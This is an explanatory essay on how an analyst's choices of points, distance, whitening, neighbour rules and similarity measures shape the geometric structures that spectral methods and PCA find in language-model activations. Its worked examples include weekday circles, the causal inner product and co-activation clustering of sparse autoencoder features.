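# How the analyst's choice of geometry shapes what interpretability methods find

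## What a geometric prior is and how spectral methods use one

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes between input and output, and much of it now looks for shapes in the vectors of numbers inside the network. Researchers plot these vectors or fit curves to them, and report that the days of the week lie on a circle or that the years of a century lie along a curve. Many shapes can fit the same finite set of points, so the analyst has to add an assumption, such as a way to measure distance, a rule for which points are neighbours, or a preference for smooth curves over jagged ones. A geometric prior is an assumption of this kind, made before looking at the data. The term "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means what one believes before seeing the evidence. Interpretability researchers use it more loosely and often leave the assumption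 unstated.

### Activations, manifolds and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation, which has 4,096 entries in a mid-sized model such as Mistral 7B. The word "Monday" in a sentence is therefore a point in a 4,096-dimensional space at each layer, and a thousand sentences containing the word give a thousand points.

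For some years, the working assumption was that a concept corresponds to a single direction in this space, with more of the concept further along it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found exceptions in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. In Mistral 7B and GPT-2, the activations for weekdays and for months each lie around a circle in calendar order, and in GPT-2 so do those for the years of the twentieth century. A representation manifold is a low-dimensional, possibly curved set on which the activations for one concept appear to lie. A circle is one-dimensional, and the surface of a ball is two-dimensional. *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, adds a manifold of colours, and *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) plots 38 objects of the night sky from the activations of Mistral Large 2.

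A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions, called features. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, sets negative results to zero, and uses the resulting values as the amount of each feature to add. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the number of features in use, and that penalty is itself an assumption about the shape of the activations. The SAEs that Engels and colleagues trained on Mistral 7B have 65,536 features each. A circle does not fit into one direction, so an SAE splits it across several features. When Engels and colleagues trained a small SAE with ten features on points around a single circle, the features spread out around it, with no natural position for any of them, and only some were active for any one point. To recover the circle, an analyst has to group its features,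 which requires a measure of which features belong together.

### From similarities to the graph Laplacian

Spectral methods are a standard way to do the gathering. They read structure from the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of a matrix that the analyst builds from the data. (An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor.)

The raw material is a table of affinities. For n points, the affinity matrix W has an entry wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for each pair, large when points i and j are similar, and the same in both directions. For SAE features, Engels and colleagues took the angle between two directions as the basis. For data points a common choice is exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/t), which fades with distance at a rate that t controls. One can picture W as a graph, with the points as vertices and the affinities as weights on the edges between them. The degree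 of a point is the sum of its affinities, dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ, and the degree matrix D has these sums on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian comes in three forms:

- unnormalised: L = D − W
- symmetric: L_sym = D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2)
- random-walk: L_rw = D⁻¹ L

L_sym and L_rw have the same eigenvalues, and multiplying an eigenvector of L_rw by D^(1/2) gives the matching eigenvector of L_sym. In *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, von Luxburg (2007) warns that authors tend to call whichever matrix they use "the" graph Laplacian, so readers have to check which one is meant. The choice of Laplacian only rescales the eigenvalues if all points have the same degree, but it can change the result if some points have many more neighbours than others.

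What makes L useful is the quantity one gets by applying it to a function on the points, meaning one number fᵢ for each point. The Dirichlet energy of f is

fᵀLf = ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

The factor of ½ appears because the sum counts each pair twice. The identity follows from writing the left side as Σᵢ dᵢfᵢ² − Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ, substituting dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ, and completing the square. The energy is low when f changes little between points of high affinity. Pairs with no edge contribute nothing, however much their values differ.

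In *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, Wang and Gao (2026) placed simple coloured objects at random in synthetic rooms and showed the scenes to vision-language models. They built a graph from the objects' true positions, with affinities that decrease with distance, and computed the Dirichlet energy of the activations on that graph. The energy is low when nearby objects have similar activations. Adding it as a penalty during 500 steps of fine-tuning improved results on some spatial tasks by up to 12.1% over ordinary fine-tuning and competing methods. Most studies of activations don't have known positions or other ground truth, so they must build the graph from the activations themselves.

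### Why the lowest eigenvectors are the smoothest functions

A constant function has the least energy, zero, but it gives every point the same value, so the analyst learns nothing from it. Shrinking a function also lowers its energy. The analyst therefore requires that Σfᵢ² = 1, which fixes the function's size, and that the values sum to zero, which rules out the constant.

Because L is symmetric, it has n eigenvectors u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁ at right angles to one another, with eigenvalues 0 = λ₀ ≤ λ₁ ≤ … ≤ λₙ₋₁. Any f is a mixture c₀u₀ + c₁u₁ + …, and its energy is Σ λₖcₖ². The squared coefficients add up to 1, so the energy is a weighted average of the eigenvalues and is smallest when all the weight is on the smallest one. On a connected graph, u₀ is constant. The smoothest function at right angles to u₀ is u₁, with energy λ₁. The smoothest function at right angles to both u₀ and u₁ is u₂, and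 so on, with higher eigenvectors oscillating more.

When a graph is in several disconnected pieces, a function that is constant on each piece has zero energy, and von Luxburg proves that the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of pieces. If a few weak edges connect the pieces, the lowest eigenvectors are almost constant on each piece, so spectral clustering groups points by their values in these eigenvectors to recover the pieces. Engels and colleagues found their circles in GPT-2 by using spectral clustering to sort roughly 25,000 SAE features into 1,000 groups, then looking through about half of the groups by eye.

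Belkin and Niyogi (2003), in *Laplacian Eigenmaps for Dimensionality Reduction and Data Representation*, used the same eigenvectors as coordinates. Their method, Laplacian eigenmaps, joins nearby points, gives each edge a weight, and solves Lf = λDf, which is the eigenvalue problem of L_rw in another notation. The analyst discards the constant solution and keeps the next m, so point i has coordinates (f₁(i), …, f_m(i)). This placement minimises the weighted sum of squared distances between neighbours, subject to a constraint that stops the points from collapsing together. The method uses the original vectors only to build W, so two data sets with the same W get the same coordinates.

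A convergence theorem gives good reason to trust the picture for large samples. García Trillos, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Error estimates for spectral convergence of the graph Laplacian*, proved that if the points are an independent random sample from a smooth closed surface, the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the graph approach those of the surface's own Laplacian as the sample grows and the neighbourhoods shrink. Their error bound scales as (log n / n)^(1/(2m)), where n is the number of points and m is the dimension of the surface. For a two-dimensional surface, halving the bound takes roughly sixteen times as many points. The theorem does not apply to a handful of averaged activations, one per weekday, because they are not a random sample from a surface.

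### How PCA relates

Principal component analysis (PCA) is older and far more familiar than Laplacian eigenmaps, and many papers treat it as the neutral way to look at activations. It finds the directions along which a cloud of points varies most, which are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. The same coordinates can be computed from the n-by-n table of inner products between the points after subtracting their average. An entry in that table is large when two points lie in the same direction from the centre, so PCA also diagonalises a similarity matrix. PCA keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while Laplacian eigenmaps keep those with the smallest. This difference is superficial, because the pseudo-inverse of the graph Laplacian L has the same eigenvectors as L but turns each non-zero eigenvalue λ into 1/λ, which makes the smallest of them the largest, as the tutorial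 *Graph Signal Processing* (2019) explains. *A Kernel View of the Dimensionality Reduction of Manifolds* (Ham, Lee and colleagues, 2004) describes Laplacian eigenmaps and two related methods as PCA on specially constructed similarity matrices.

PCA also has a geometric prior, because it uses inner products to compare every pair of points, near or far, along straight lines through the full space. Methods that use a neighbourhood graph directly compare only the points that the analyst has defined as close, and derive long distances from the short ones.

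### Seven weekdays and one edge

Joining the seven days of the week in order from Monday to Sunday, with weight 1 on each edge, gives a path graph. Its Laplacian has 1 on the diagonal for Monday and Sunday, 2 for the five days between, and −1 for each joined pair. *Spectral Graph Theory and its Applications* (Spielman, 2004) derives the eigenvalues by treating a path of n vertices as a ring of 2n vertices folded flat, so that each path vertex corresponds to two ring vertices. The path's eigenvectors come from the ring eigenvectors that have equal values at both vertices of every pair. For seven days, the eigenvalues are 2 − 2cos(πk/7) with k from 0 to 6, which gives 0, 0.198, 0.753, 1.555, 2.445, 3.247 and 3.802.

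Now add the edge from Sunday to Monday. Four of the 49 entries in the matrix change. The graph is a cycle, its eigenvalues are 2 − 2cos(2πk/7), and the list reads 0, then 0.753 twice, 2.445 twice and 3.802 twice. The first two eigenvectors after the constant give these coordinates, scaled alike in both cases:

| Day | Path | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (0.97, 0.90) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| Tuesday | (0.78, 0.22) | (0.62, 0.78) |
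| Wednesday | (0.43, −0.62) | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | (0.00, −1.00) | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | (−0.43, −0.62) | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | (−0.78, 0.22) | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | (−0.97, 0.90) | (0.62, −0.78) |

The path puts the days on a parabola, with Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, 1.95 apart. The cycle puts them on a circle, where neighbouring days, including Sunday and Monday, are all 0.87 apart.

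The Dirichlet energy explains the switch. On the path, the smoothest function is a steady decline from Monday to Sunday, with energy 0.198 at unit size. The new edge joins the two ends of that decline, where the values differ most, and raises the function's energy to 1.284. The path's second eigenvector has equal values on Monday and Sunday, so the new edge adds no energy and it remains an eigenvector, with energy 0.753. A second wave, shifted by a quarter of a week, now has the same energy, and the two together trace the circle. Belkin and Niyogi's equation Lf = λDf gives different eigenvalues but again produces an open curve and a circle. By the formulas in the textbook chapter *Eigenvalues and the Laplacian of a graph*, the first non-zero eigenvalue is 0.134 for the path and 0.377, occurring twice, for the cycle.

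The calculation uses only the edges, not the activations, so any seven vectors labeled with weekdays, even random ones, give the parabola with the first list of edges and the circle with the second. If the seven activations are evenly spaced around a circle, PCA gives the circle, but an analyst who joined the days from Monday to Sunday without joining Sunday back to Monday still gets the parabola.

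Analysts usually derive edges from distances rather than drawing them by hand, but some analyses do use calendar order. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, averaged the activations for each weekday and, following earlier work, fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages in calendar order. They also checked that the shortest round trip through the seven points visits the days in that order. This check is good evidence for the order, but it can't show that the days form a closed loop, because a round trip is closed by definition. The angles between neighbouring days are better evidence of a loop. In Llama-3.1-8B they range from 44 to 60 degrees, where seven equal gaps would each be about 51, so the gap between Sunday and Monday is in line with the others. A rule that joins only days closer than some cut-off distance could still break the ring. If the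 seven averages were equally far from the centre, the distances between neighbours would range from 0.75 to 1.00 of the ring's radius, and any cut-off between those two values would leave at least one neighbouring pair without an edge.

The closed curve adds a second assumption, that the points between the days mean something. Engels and colleagues had seen phrases like "early morning" shift a weekday's activation towards the day before, and suggested that the circle might carry continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shift it by at most 6.3 degrees, and that phrases such as "very rainy" shift it about as much. When they moved the activation halfway to the next day, the model's predicted hour for a train's departure changed by less than 0.02 hours. When they moved an early-layer activation around the curve in equal steps, the model's output barely changed near each day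 and changed fast in between, which looks more like seven separate states than a continuous ring. They caution that nobody yet understands what causes the regions of low sensitivity, and that a continuous concept such as colour might well behave differently from weekdays, which are discrete. But the arcs in the plot came from the curve-fitting, and testing whether the model uses them took separate experiments.

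### The order of decisions

An analysis of this kind involves seven decisions, and each one limits what the later ones can recover.

1. Points. The analyst may compare single activations, averages over many prompts (as Gupta and colleagues did) or SAE features (as Engels and colleagues did).
2. Distance. Angle and straight-line distance are the usual candidates. García Trillos and colleagues use straight lines through the full space for want of anything better, since distance along the manifold requires knowing the manifold.
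3. Neighbours. Some rule has to say which pairs get an edge. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues could recover their weekday cluster only at middling similarity thresholds: a low threshold lumped all the features together and a high one left each feature on its own.
4. Bandwidth. This is the length scale at which affinity fades, set by t in the formula above. An infinite t gives every edge the weight 1, as in the weekday example.
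5. Density correction. Data rarely cover a shape evenly, and the analyst decides whether thickly sampled stretches should count for more.
6. Reading. Somebody has to choose how many eigenvectors to keep and what to call the shape they make.
7. Test. The last decision is what to compare the result with, whether other reasonable settings or data that lack the structure altogether.

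## Choosing the points and the distance between them

Single-token activations keep the variation between contexts, such as the shift that Engels and colleagues saw with "early morning", but they also carry unrelated information about the sentence. Averaging over m prompts reduces independent noise by a factor of √m, but if the activations lie on a curve, their average usually doesn't. For example, if the activations for one concept are spread evenly over 120 degrees of a circle, their average is only 0.83 of the radius from the center, where the model may never produce an activation.

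SAE features are directions rather than observations, so a graph of features cannot show where on a circle the activations gather. Features on the same circle can also be dissimilar. If ten features are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.81 and opposite features have −1, so a clustering method has to connect opposite features through the ones in between. *Feature Manifolds*, an article on this approach, notes that it is unclear why the method does not find more multi-dimensional features.

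### Centring, length and angle

The Euclidean distance between points x and y is the length of x − y. Their cosine similarity is the inner product x·y divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. Centring the points, which means subtracting their average from each one, doesn't change Euclidean distances but can change cosines a great deal. For example, if the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 whose centre is 10 units from the origin, at right angles to the circle's plane, the cosines between different days range from 0.981 to 0.996. After centring, they range from −0.90 to 0.62. A rule that joins points with a cosine above 0.9 would join every pair before centring and none after.

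Scaling every vector to length 1 makes the choice between Euclidean distance and cosine similarity matter less, because then ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2cos θ, and both rank pairs in the same order. It also discards any information in the lengths. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for analogies by clustering the difference vectors between pairs of words. With raw differences, two pairs in the same cluster form a parallelogram, as man, woman, king and queen are supposed to. Normalised differences only have to point the same way, so Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern can count as a match even if one difference is longer than the other and the four points form a trapezoid.

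Other options include distances based on how the model's outputs differ between two activations. According to *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025), a fitted direction depends on the layer, the data, the centring, the inner product and the extraction method.

### When whitening makes every distance equal

Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a few high-variance directions can dominate the distances between points. Whitening, a common remedy, replaces each point x with z = S^(−1/2)(x − x̄), where x̄ is the mean and S is the covariance matrix. The whitened data have variance 1 in every direction. The Euclidean distance between two whitened points is the Mahalanobis distance between the original points.

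With few points in many dimensions, whitening destroys all the information in the distances. Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, proved that if n points span n − 1 dimensions, the most they can span after centring, then whitening them by their own covariance puts every pair at the same distance, √(2(n − 1)). (S has no inverse in the full space, so the analyst whitens within the space the points span.) The proof is short:

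1. Put the whitened points in the rows of a matrix Z, with n rows and n − 1 columns. Whitening means that ZᵀZ = (n − 1)I.
2. Let P = ZZᵀ/(n − 1), the table of inner products between points, rescaled. P is symmetric and P² = P, so P is an orthogonal projection, and its rank is n − 1.
3. The points are centred, so P sends the constant vector to zero. Only one projection of rank n − 1 does that: P = I − J/n, where J is the matrix of ones.
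4. Each point therefore has inner product (n − 1)²/n with itself and −(n − 1)/n with every other point. The squared distance between any two is 2(n − 1)²/n + 2(n − 1)/n = 2(n − 1).

From step 3 onwards, the original positions no longer affect the calculation. The result is a regular simplex, which generalises the equilateral triangle and the regular tetrahedron. Abramson and Goldstein prove in *A Statistical Characterization of Regular Simplices* that n points in n − 1 dimensions are equidistant if and only if their covariance is a multiple of the identity.

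For seven weekday averages, the common distance is √12, or 3.46. The theorem would not apply if the averages lay exactly in a plane, because they would span only two dimensions, but any noise outside the plane makes it apply. Suppose the averages combine a circle of radius 1, which goes around once a week, with two circles of radius 0.1, one going around twice a week and the other three times, each in its own plane. The large circle then accounts for 98% of the variance.

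| Days apart | Distance before whitening | Distance after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 3.46 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 3.46 |

Whitening raises the two small components to the size of the circle. With the common radius set to 1, the three components contribute 0.753, 2.445 and 3.802 to the squared distance between each pair of points. Which component contributes which value depends on the pair, but the total is always 7, so a graph built from these distances has the same weight on every edge. All functions that sum to zero and have unit size then have the same Dirichlet energy, so the "lowest" eigenvectors are whichever ones the software returns.

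Pires and Branco also proved that, even without whitening, n points spanning n − 1 dimensions can be projected to match any flat arrangement of n points, up to a linear stretch and a shift. They demonstrated this on 400 face photographs of 10,304 pixels each and on 62 tissue samples with 2,000 gene measurements each. So any seven points in general position, even random ones, can be projected onto a plane where they lie on an ellipse in calendar order. A circle is therefore very weak evidence if the weekday labels were used to search for the plane. PCA picks its plane by variance, without using the labels, so a circle in the first two components is stronger evidence. The problem fades only gradually as the dimension falls. With just 10 randomly chosen genes for the 62 tissue samples, part of the requested pattern was still visible.

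### Whitening with a broader covariance

The collapse happens because the seven points determine the covariance used to rescale them. An analyst can instead estimate S from a million tokens of ordinary text and apply the resulting matrix to the seven averages. The matrix is then a fixed linear map, so the seven points need not have identity covariance after it is applied, and their distances generally stay unequal. The circle may become an ellipse, but the days keep their order around it unless noise from other directions obscures it.

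How broad the sample must be depends on the ratio of points to dimensions. In *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) studied networks trained on whitened data. When there are no more points than dimensions, whitening turns the table of inner products between samples into the identity matrix. If the test points are whitened together with the training points, a network with a fully connected, randomly initialised first layer cannot generalise to them at all. Wadia and colleagues expect the effect to be minimal when points far outnumber dimensions. Between these extremes, the distortion is measurable. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) gives the case of 5,000 Gaussian points in 768 dimensions, about 6.5 per dimension, where the distances from the centre have a standard deviation of 0.649 after whitening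 instead of the theoretical 0.707.

Even with a well-estimated covariance, whitening assumes that a direction in which the model's activations hardly vary matters as much as one in which they vary a lot. *A new model for natural groupings in high-dimensional data* (2019) warns that whitening amplifies noise, so an analyst has to find the direction separating two clusters much more precisely to see them apart. Whitening changes the geometry more when the variances are more uneven. Among the SAE features that Li and colleagues studied in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, variance falls off roughly as a power law with slope −0.47. At that slope, the hundredth direction has about a ninth of the variance of the first, and whitening would make the two equal.

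### The causal inner product

At the last layer of a language model there is an argument that whitening is the right choice, and not just a convenient one. The model turns its final activation λ(x) for a text x into next-token probabilities by taking inner products with an unembedding vector γ(y) for each token y:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ by Aγ and every λ by (A⁻¹)ᵀλ leaves all the probabilities the same but can change the angles between unembedding vectors. The model's outputs therefore give no reason to prefer the Euclidean angle between "dog" and "cat" over the angle after some other invertible linear map. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the training objective does not identify the Euclidean inner product either, and calls it surprising that Euclidean geometry still captures some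 meaning in models like LLaMA-2. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes more generally that the hypothesis that models represent concepts linearly is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed choosing the inner product based on meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as with the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to. A causal inner product makes the directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal. In practice, they estimate it by whitening the unembedding vectors with the covariance of the whole vocabulary. Gemma-2B, the main model in their later work, has 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, or 125 tokens per dimension,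 so this is whitening with a broad covariance and the simplex theorem does not apply.

The causal inner product is defined to make separable concepts orthogonal, which doesn't guarantee that orthogonal concepts are separable. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) takes near-zero causal inner products between concepts as a sign that they are approximately separable. But in 2,048 dimensions the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.022, so meaningless directions would also give values near zero.

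Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the idea to hierarchies. Making a text more likely to continue with an animal word should not change the odds of a mammal against a bird. From this requirement they derived that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between "mammal" and "animal":

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

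They tested the prediction on WordNet, a hierarchical database of English words, using 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words each in Gemma's vocabulary. To estimate each category's vector, they used a variant of linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which looks for a direction on which the category's words project to nearly the same value, well away from other words. After whitening, the cosine between the parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors was close to zero across the hierarchy, but with centring alone it was not. The orthogonality therefore depends on both the model and the inner product, as the theory predicts.

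An intervention gives a different kind of evidence, because the inner product between an activation and an unembedding vector is the one quantity that no choice of A can change. Adding the plant-to-animal direction to the final activation raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed those of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06, with a spread of 1.2 across word pairs. However, the direction was estimated from the same words used to measure the effect, and LDA favors directions along which animal words differ little from each other, so the small change for reptile over mammal words is partly a result of the method.

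### Random concepts and shuffled words

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that Park and colleagues' method produces the same pictures for concepts with no hierarchy or no meaning. They ran the original code on emotion words, on five nonsense categories of around a hundred unrelated objects each, and on random unembedding vectors from an untrained model, and the plots looked just as orthogonal. In the abstract of the conference version, they call the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

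Golechha and colleagues begin their theoretical argument with a toy vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions, and take whitening to make the token vectors orthogonal. If a, b and c are called "bleggs" and a alone is called a "lant", the orthogonality relations hold for this invented hierarchy, so observing them gives no information about the model. However, this requires a correction to how they represent "blegg". They use the sum a + b + c, for which the inner product of blegg with lant minus blegg is −2, whereas the average (a + b + c)/3 gives zero. They also leave out centring, which turns the six orthogonal vectors into a simplex, but the relation with averages still holds.

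Real vocabularies have many more tokens than dimensions, but Park and colleagues show in an appendix that much the same thing happens. Suppose a parent category has N words, a child category contains some of them, and the word vectors are nearly orthogonal with squared length d. The average of the parent's words then has a squared length of about d/N. Its inner product with the average of the child's words is also about d/N, however many words the child has. The difference between the two averages is therefore nearly orthogonal to the parent's average, simply because the child's words are a subset of the parent's.

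Park replied to the criticism on the forum LessWrong. He pointed out that the emotion plot shows the plane spanned by "sadness" and "emotions", and that the critics had never estimated a vector for "joy". When he estimated one from their word lists, its cosine with "sadness" was 0.22. The cosine between "sadness" and "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, so the two are far from orthogonal. He also agreed that the original experiments didn't have enough baselines, and a revised version of the paper added three.

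One control replaces the parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosine moves far from zero, which Park and colleagues take to show that the orthogonality is not a by-product of high dimension. But if u and v are unrelated vectors of equal length, at right angles to each other, the cosine between u − v and v is −0.71, because v appears in both. Random pairs would therefore fail this test in any high-dimensional space, so their failure is weak evidence about the true parents.

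The second baseline shuffles the unembedding vectors among the words, which removes meaning but keeps the subsets. The orthogonality remains, as the appendix predicts and as the critics claimed. The third baseline repeats the shuffle but estimates each category from its own random 70% of words, so the words used for a child are no longer a subset of those used for its parent. The shuffled cosines drop to around −0.2, while the real ones stay near zero. Simple averages would give about the same drop, with an expected cosine of −0.24 for a child with half of its parent's words. The real cosines stay near zero because the words in a category have something in common, so different samples of animal words give nearly the same vector.

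This rules out subsets as the whole explanation. Two other results in the paper seem to be better evidence of semantic structure, since they do not rely on a cosine of zero. Held-out words from a category project onto its vector at about the predicted value, and sibling categories such as mammals and birds have similar vectors. Both effects disappear after shuffling. The critics have a stronger case against the claim that categories such as mammal, bird and fish form a polytope with one corner each, because a handful of points in 2,048 dimensions will form a simplex almost regardless of what they stand for. Park replies that the theory makes a stronger prediction, that the words of each category concentrate at its corner, though he concedes that the real projections are slightly dispersed.

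Later work supports the hierarchy more than the exact right angles. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a hierarchical arrangement from how often words appear near each other, and finds it in both word2vec, an early word-embedding method, and large language models. The first principal components separate the coarse branches, and later ones separate the fine branches. The paper concludes that the geometry is "real and robust" but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions. The components are ordered by variance, so whitening the same words by their own covariance would erase the coarse-to-fine order. Whitening the unembeddings yields an inner product for the final layer only, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of the internal layers, where most interpretability work is done, as an open question.

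### Similarity from co-activation

Co-activation counts two SAE features as similar if they tend to be active on the same inputs, so it doesn't need an inner product. Li and colleagues used it to test whether features that are active together also lie close together. They ran 50,000 documents from The Pile, a public text collection, through Gemma-2-2B and recorded the activity of a 16,000-feature SAE at layer 12. A feature counted as firing if its coefficient exceeded 1. They split up to 1,024 tokens from each document into blocks of 256 and counted two features as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block.

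By choosing the block length, the analyst decides which features count as occurring together. Features for Monday and Thursday might never fire on the same token, but they could easily fire in the same 256-token passage, where co-occurrence mostly reflects topic.

Li and colleagues tried five formulas for turning co-occurrence counts into affinities. Let N be the number of blocks, a and b the numbers of blocks in which each feature fires, and c the number in which both fire. The last three columns apply the formulas to three invented pairs of features, with N = 1,000. In the first pair, both features are common and co-occur exactly as often as they would by chance (a = b = 500, c = 250). In the second, both are rare but related (a = b = 10, c = 5). In the third, a rare feature fires only where a common one does (a = 10, b = 500, c = 10).

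| Affinity | Formula | Common, unrelated | Rare, related | Rare within common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | (N − a − b + 2c)/N | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Jaccard | c/(a + b − c) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Dice | 2c/(a + b) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Overlap | c/min(a, b) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Phi | (Nc − ab)/√(ab(N − a)(N − b)) | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

Jaccard, Dice and overlap do not distinguish the unrelated pair from the related one. Simple matching counts blocks where neither feature fires as agreement, so two features that fire in 10 blocks each and never together would score 0.98. Only the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, is zero when features co-occur as often as chance predicts. Phi can also be negative, whereas a standard graph Laplacian requires nonnegative edge weights.

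Li and colleagues applied spectral clustering to these affinities and called the resulting groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. The code and mathematics lobe appeared with all five affinities, which is good evidence that this division does not depend on the formula. Bhalla and colleagues also compared five similarity measures, so trying several is practical.

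To compare the lobes with geometry, they clustered the features a second time, using the cosine between feature directions, and computed the adjusted mutual information (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) between the two sets of labels. They also trained a logistic regression to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and tested it on a held-out 20% of features. They preferred phi because it agreed best with the geometry on both measures, so the agreement they reported is the most favourable of the five affinities, although picking the best of five cannot produce a result as large as theirs by luck.

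The significance figures are 954 and 74 standard deviations, and each one rejects a specific null hypothesis:

- For the 954, they randomly permuted the labels of the cosine-based clusters and recomputed the mutual information. This rejects the hypothesis that a feature's geometric cluster has nothing to do with its lobe.
- For the 74, they replaced the feature directions with random unit vectors and retrained the logistic regression. This rejects the hypothesis that a feature's lobe is no easier to predict from its real direction than from a random one.

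Both nulls remove all relation between position and function, so with 16,000 features even a modest real relation will beat them by a wide margin. Neither number is evidence on whether the lobes are separate groups or parts of a continuous range from code to prose, because spectral clustering returns however many groups the analyst specifies. Li and colleagues found that features with similar directions had higher phi coefficients at both layers they examined, but the effect was weaker at layer 0 than at layer 12.

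### Removing directions with the help of labels

The same study's search for analogies shows how much structure a choice of distance can hide. When Li and colleagues clustered the difference vectors between SAE features, they found mostly noise. They then examined the model's activations for word pairs with known relations, such as countries and their capitals, but even these rarely formed parallelograms or trapezoids. At layer 0, the largest principal component of the differences mainly reflected how much the two words' last tokens differed in length. For example, the length of "Switzerland" distorted the shape it should have formed with "Bern", "Austria" and "Vienna".

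They call such directions distractors and remove them with LDA. Using the labelled relations, LDA computes the covariance of the difference vectors within each relation (the noise) and between relations (the signal), and keeps the directions with the highest ratio of signal to noise. This amounts to whitening by the within-relation covariance and then running PCA on the relation averages. Removing the distractors made the clusters much tighter and the parallelograms and trapezoids much better.

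LDA was bound to produce some improvement, because it looks for directions in which pairs with the same label have similar differences, which is what makes a parallelogram. If there are fewer labelled pairs than dimensions, Pires and Branco's result on projections implies that there are directions in which every relation collapses to a single point, even for random vectors with random labels. The word-length effect is real, and removing it is reasonable. But the tighter clusters alone do not show how much of the structure was in the activations before the labels were used. Testing that would require fitting LDA on some of the word pairs and looking for parallelograms among the others.

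## Choosing which points count as neighbours

Once the points and the distance are settled, the analyst has to decide which pairs get an edge. Four rules are in common use:

- A radius graph joins two points if they are at most a distance r apart.
- A symmetric kNN graph joins x and y if either one is among the k nearest points to the other.
- A mutual kNN graph joins them only if each is among the k nearest points to the other.
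- A complete graph joins every pair but gives distant pairs little weight, usually the Gaussian weight exp(−‖x − y‖²/t).

"kNN graph" on its own usually means the symmetric version. The rules agree when the points are evenly spread but differ when they are not. For example, seven points on a line might form a dense group at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a sparse group at 7, 11 and 15. No radius graph recovers the two groups, because the three sparse points have no edges if r is below 4, and all seven points are connected if r is 4 or more. With k = 2, the symmetric kNN graph also connects the groups, because 3 is one of the two nearest points to 7. The mutual graph omits that edge because the two nearest points to 3 are 1 and 2, so it recovers both groups.

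Von Luxburg shows the same behaviour on two crescent-shaped clusters and a sparser round one. A radius that densely connects the points in one crescent barely connects those in the round cluster, and the symmetric kNN graph joins the round cluster to a crescent. Von Luxburg still recommends the symmetric kNN graph as a first choice, because in practice it seems less vulnerable to a badly chosen parameter. *Construction of the similarity matrix for the spectral clustering method* (2019) reached the opposite conclusion from tests on several data sets, in which radius graphs and mutual kNN graphs clearly beat symmetric kNN graphs and complete graphs.

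### Broken shapes and shortcuts

Too few edges break one shape into pieces, while too many create shortcuts, which are edges between parts of a shape that are close in the full space but far apart along the shape itself. The range between these two failures can be narrow, as a dispute in *Science* over a method called Isomap shows.

Isomap, which Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford published in 2000, estimates the distance between two points along a shape as the length of the shortest path through a neighbourhood graph. It then looks for a low-dimensional arrangement of the points that preserves these distances. The standard demonstration is the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, which Isomap unrolls. Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002), in *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, ran the published code on 1,000 points with a neighbourhood radius of 5. This worked on clean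 data, but when they added noise with a standard deviation of 2% of the data's smallest dimension, the unrolled sheet folded over itself. They argued that the right radius depends on the overall shape of the data, which the analyst is trying to find out.

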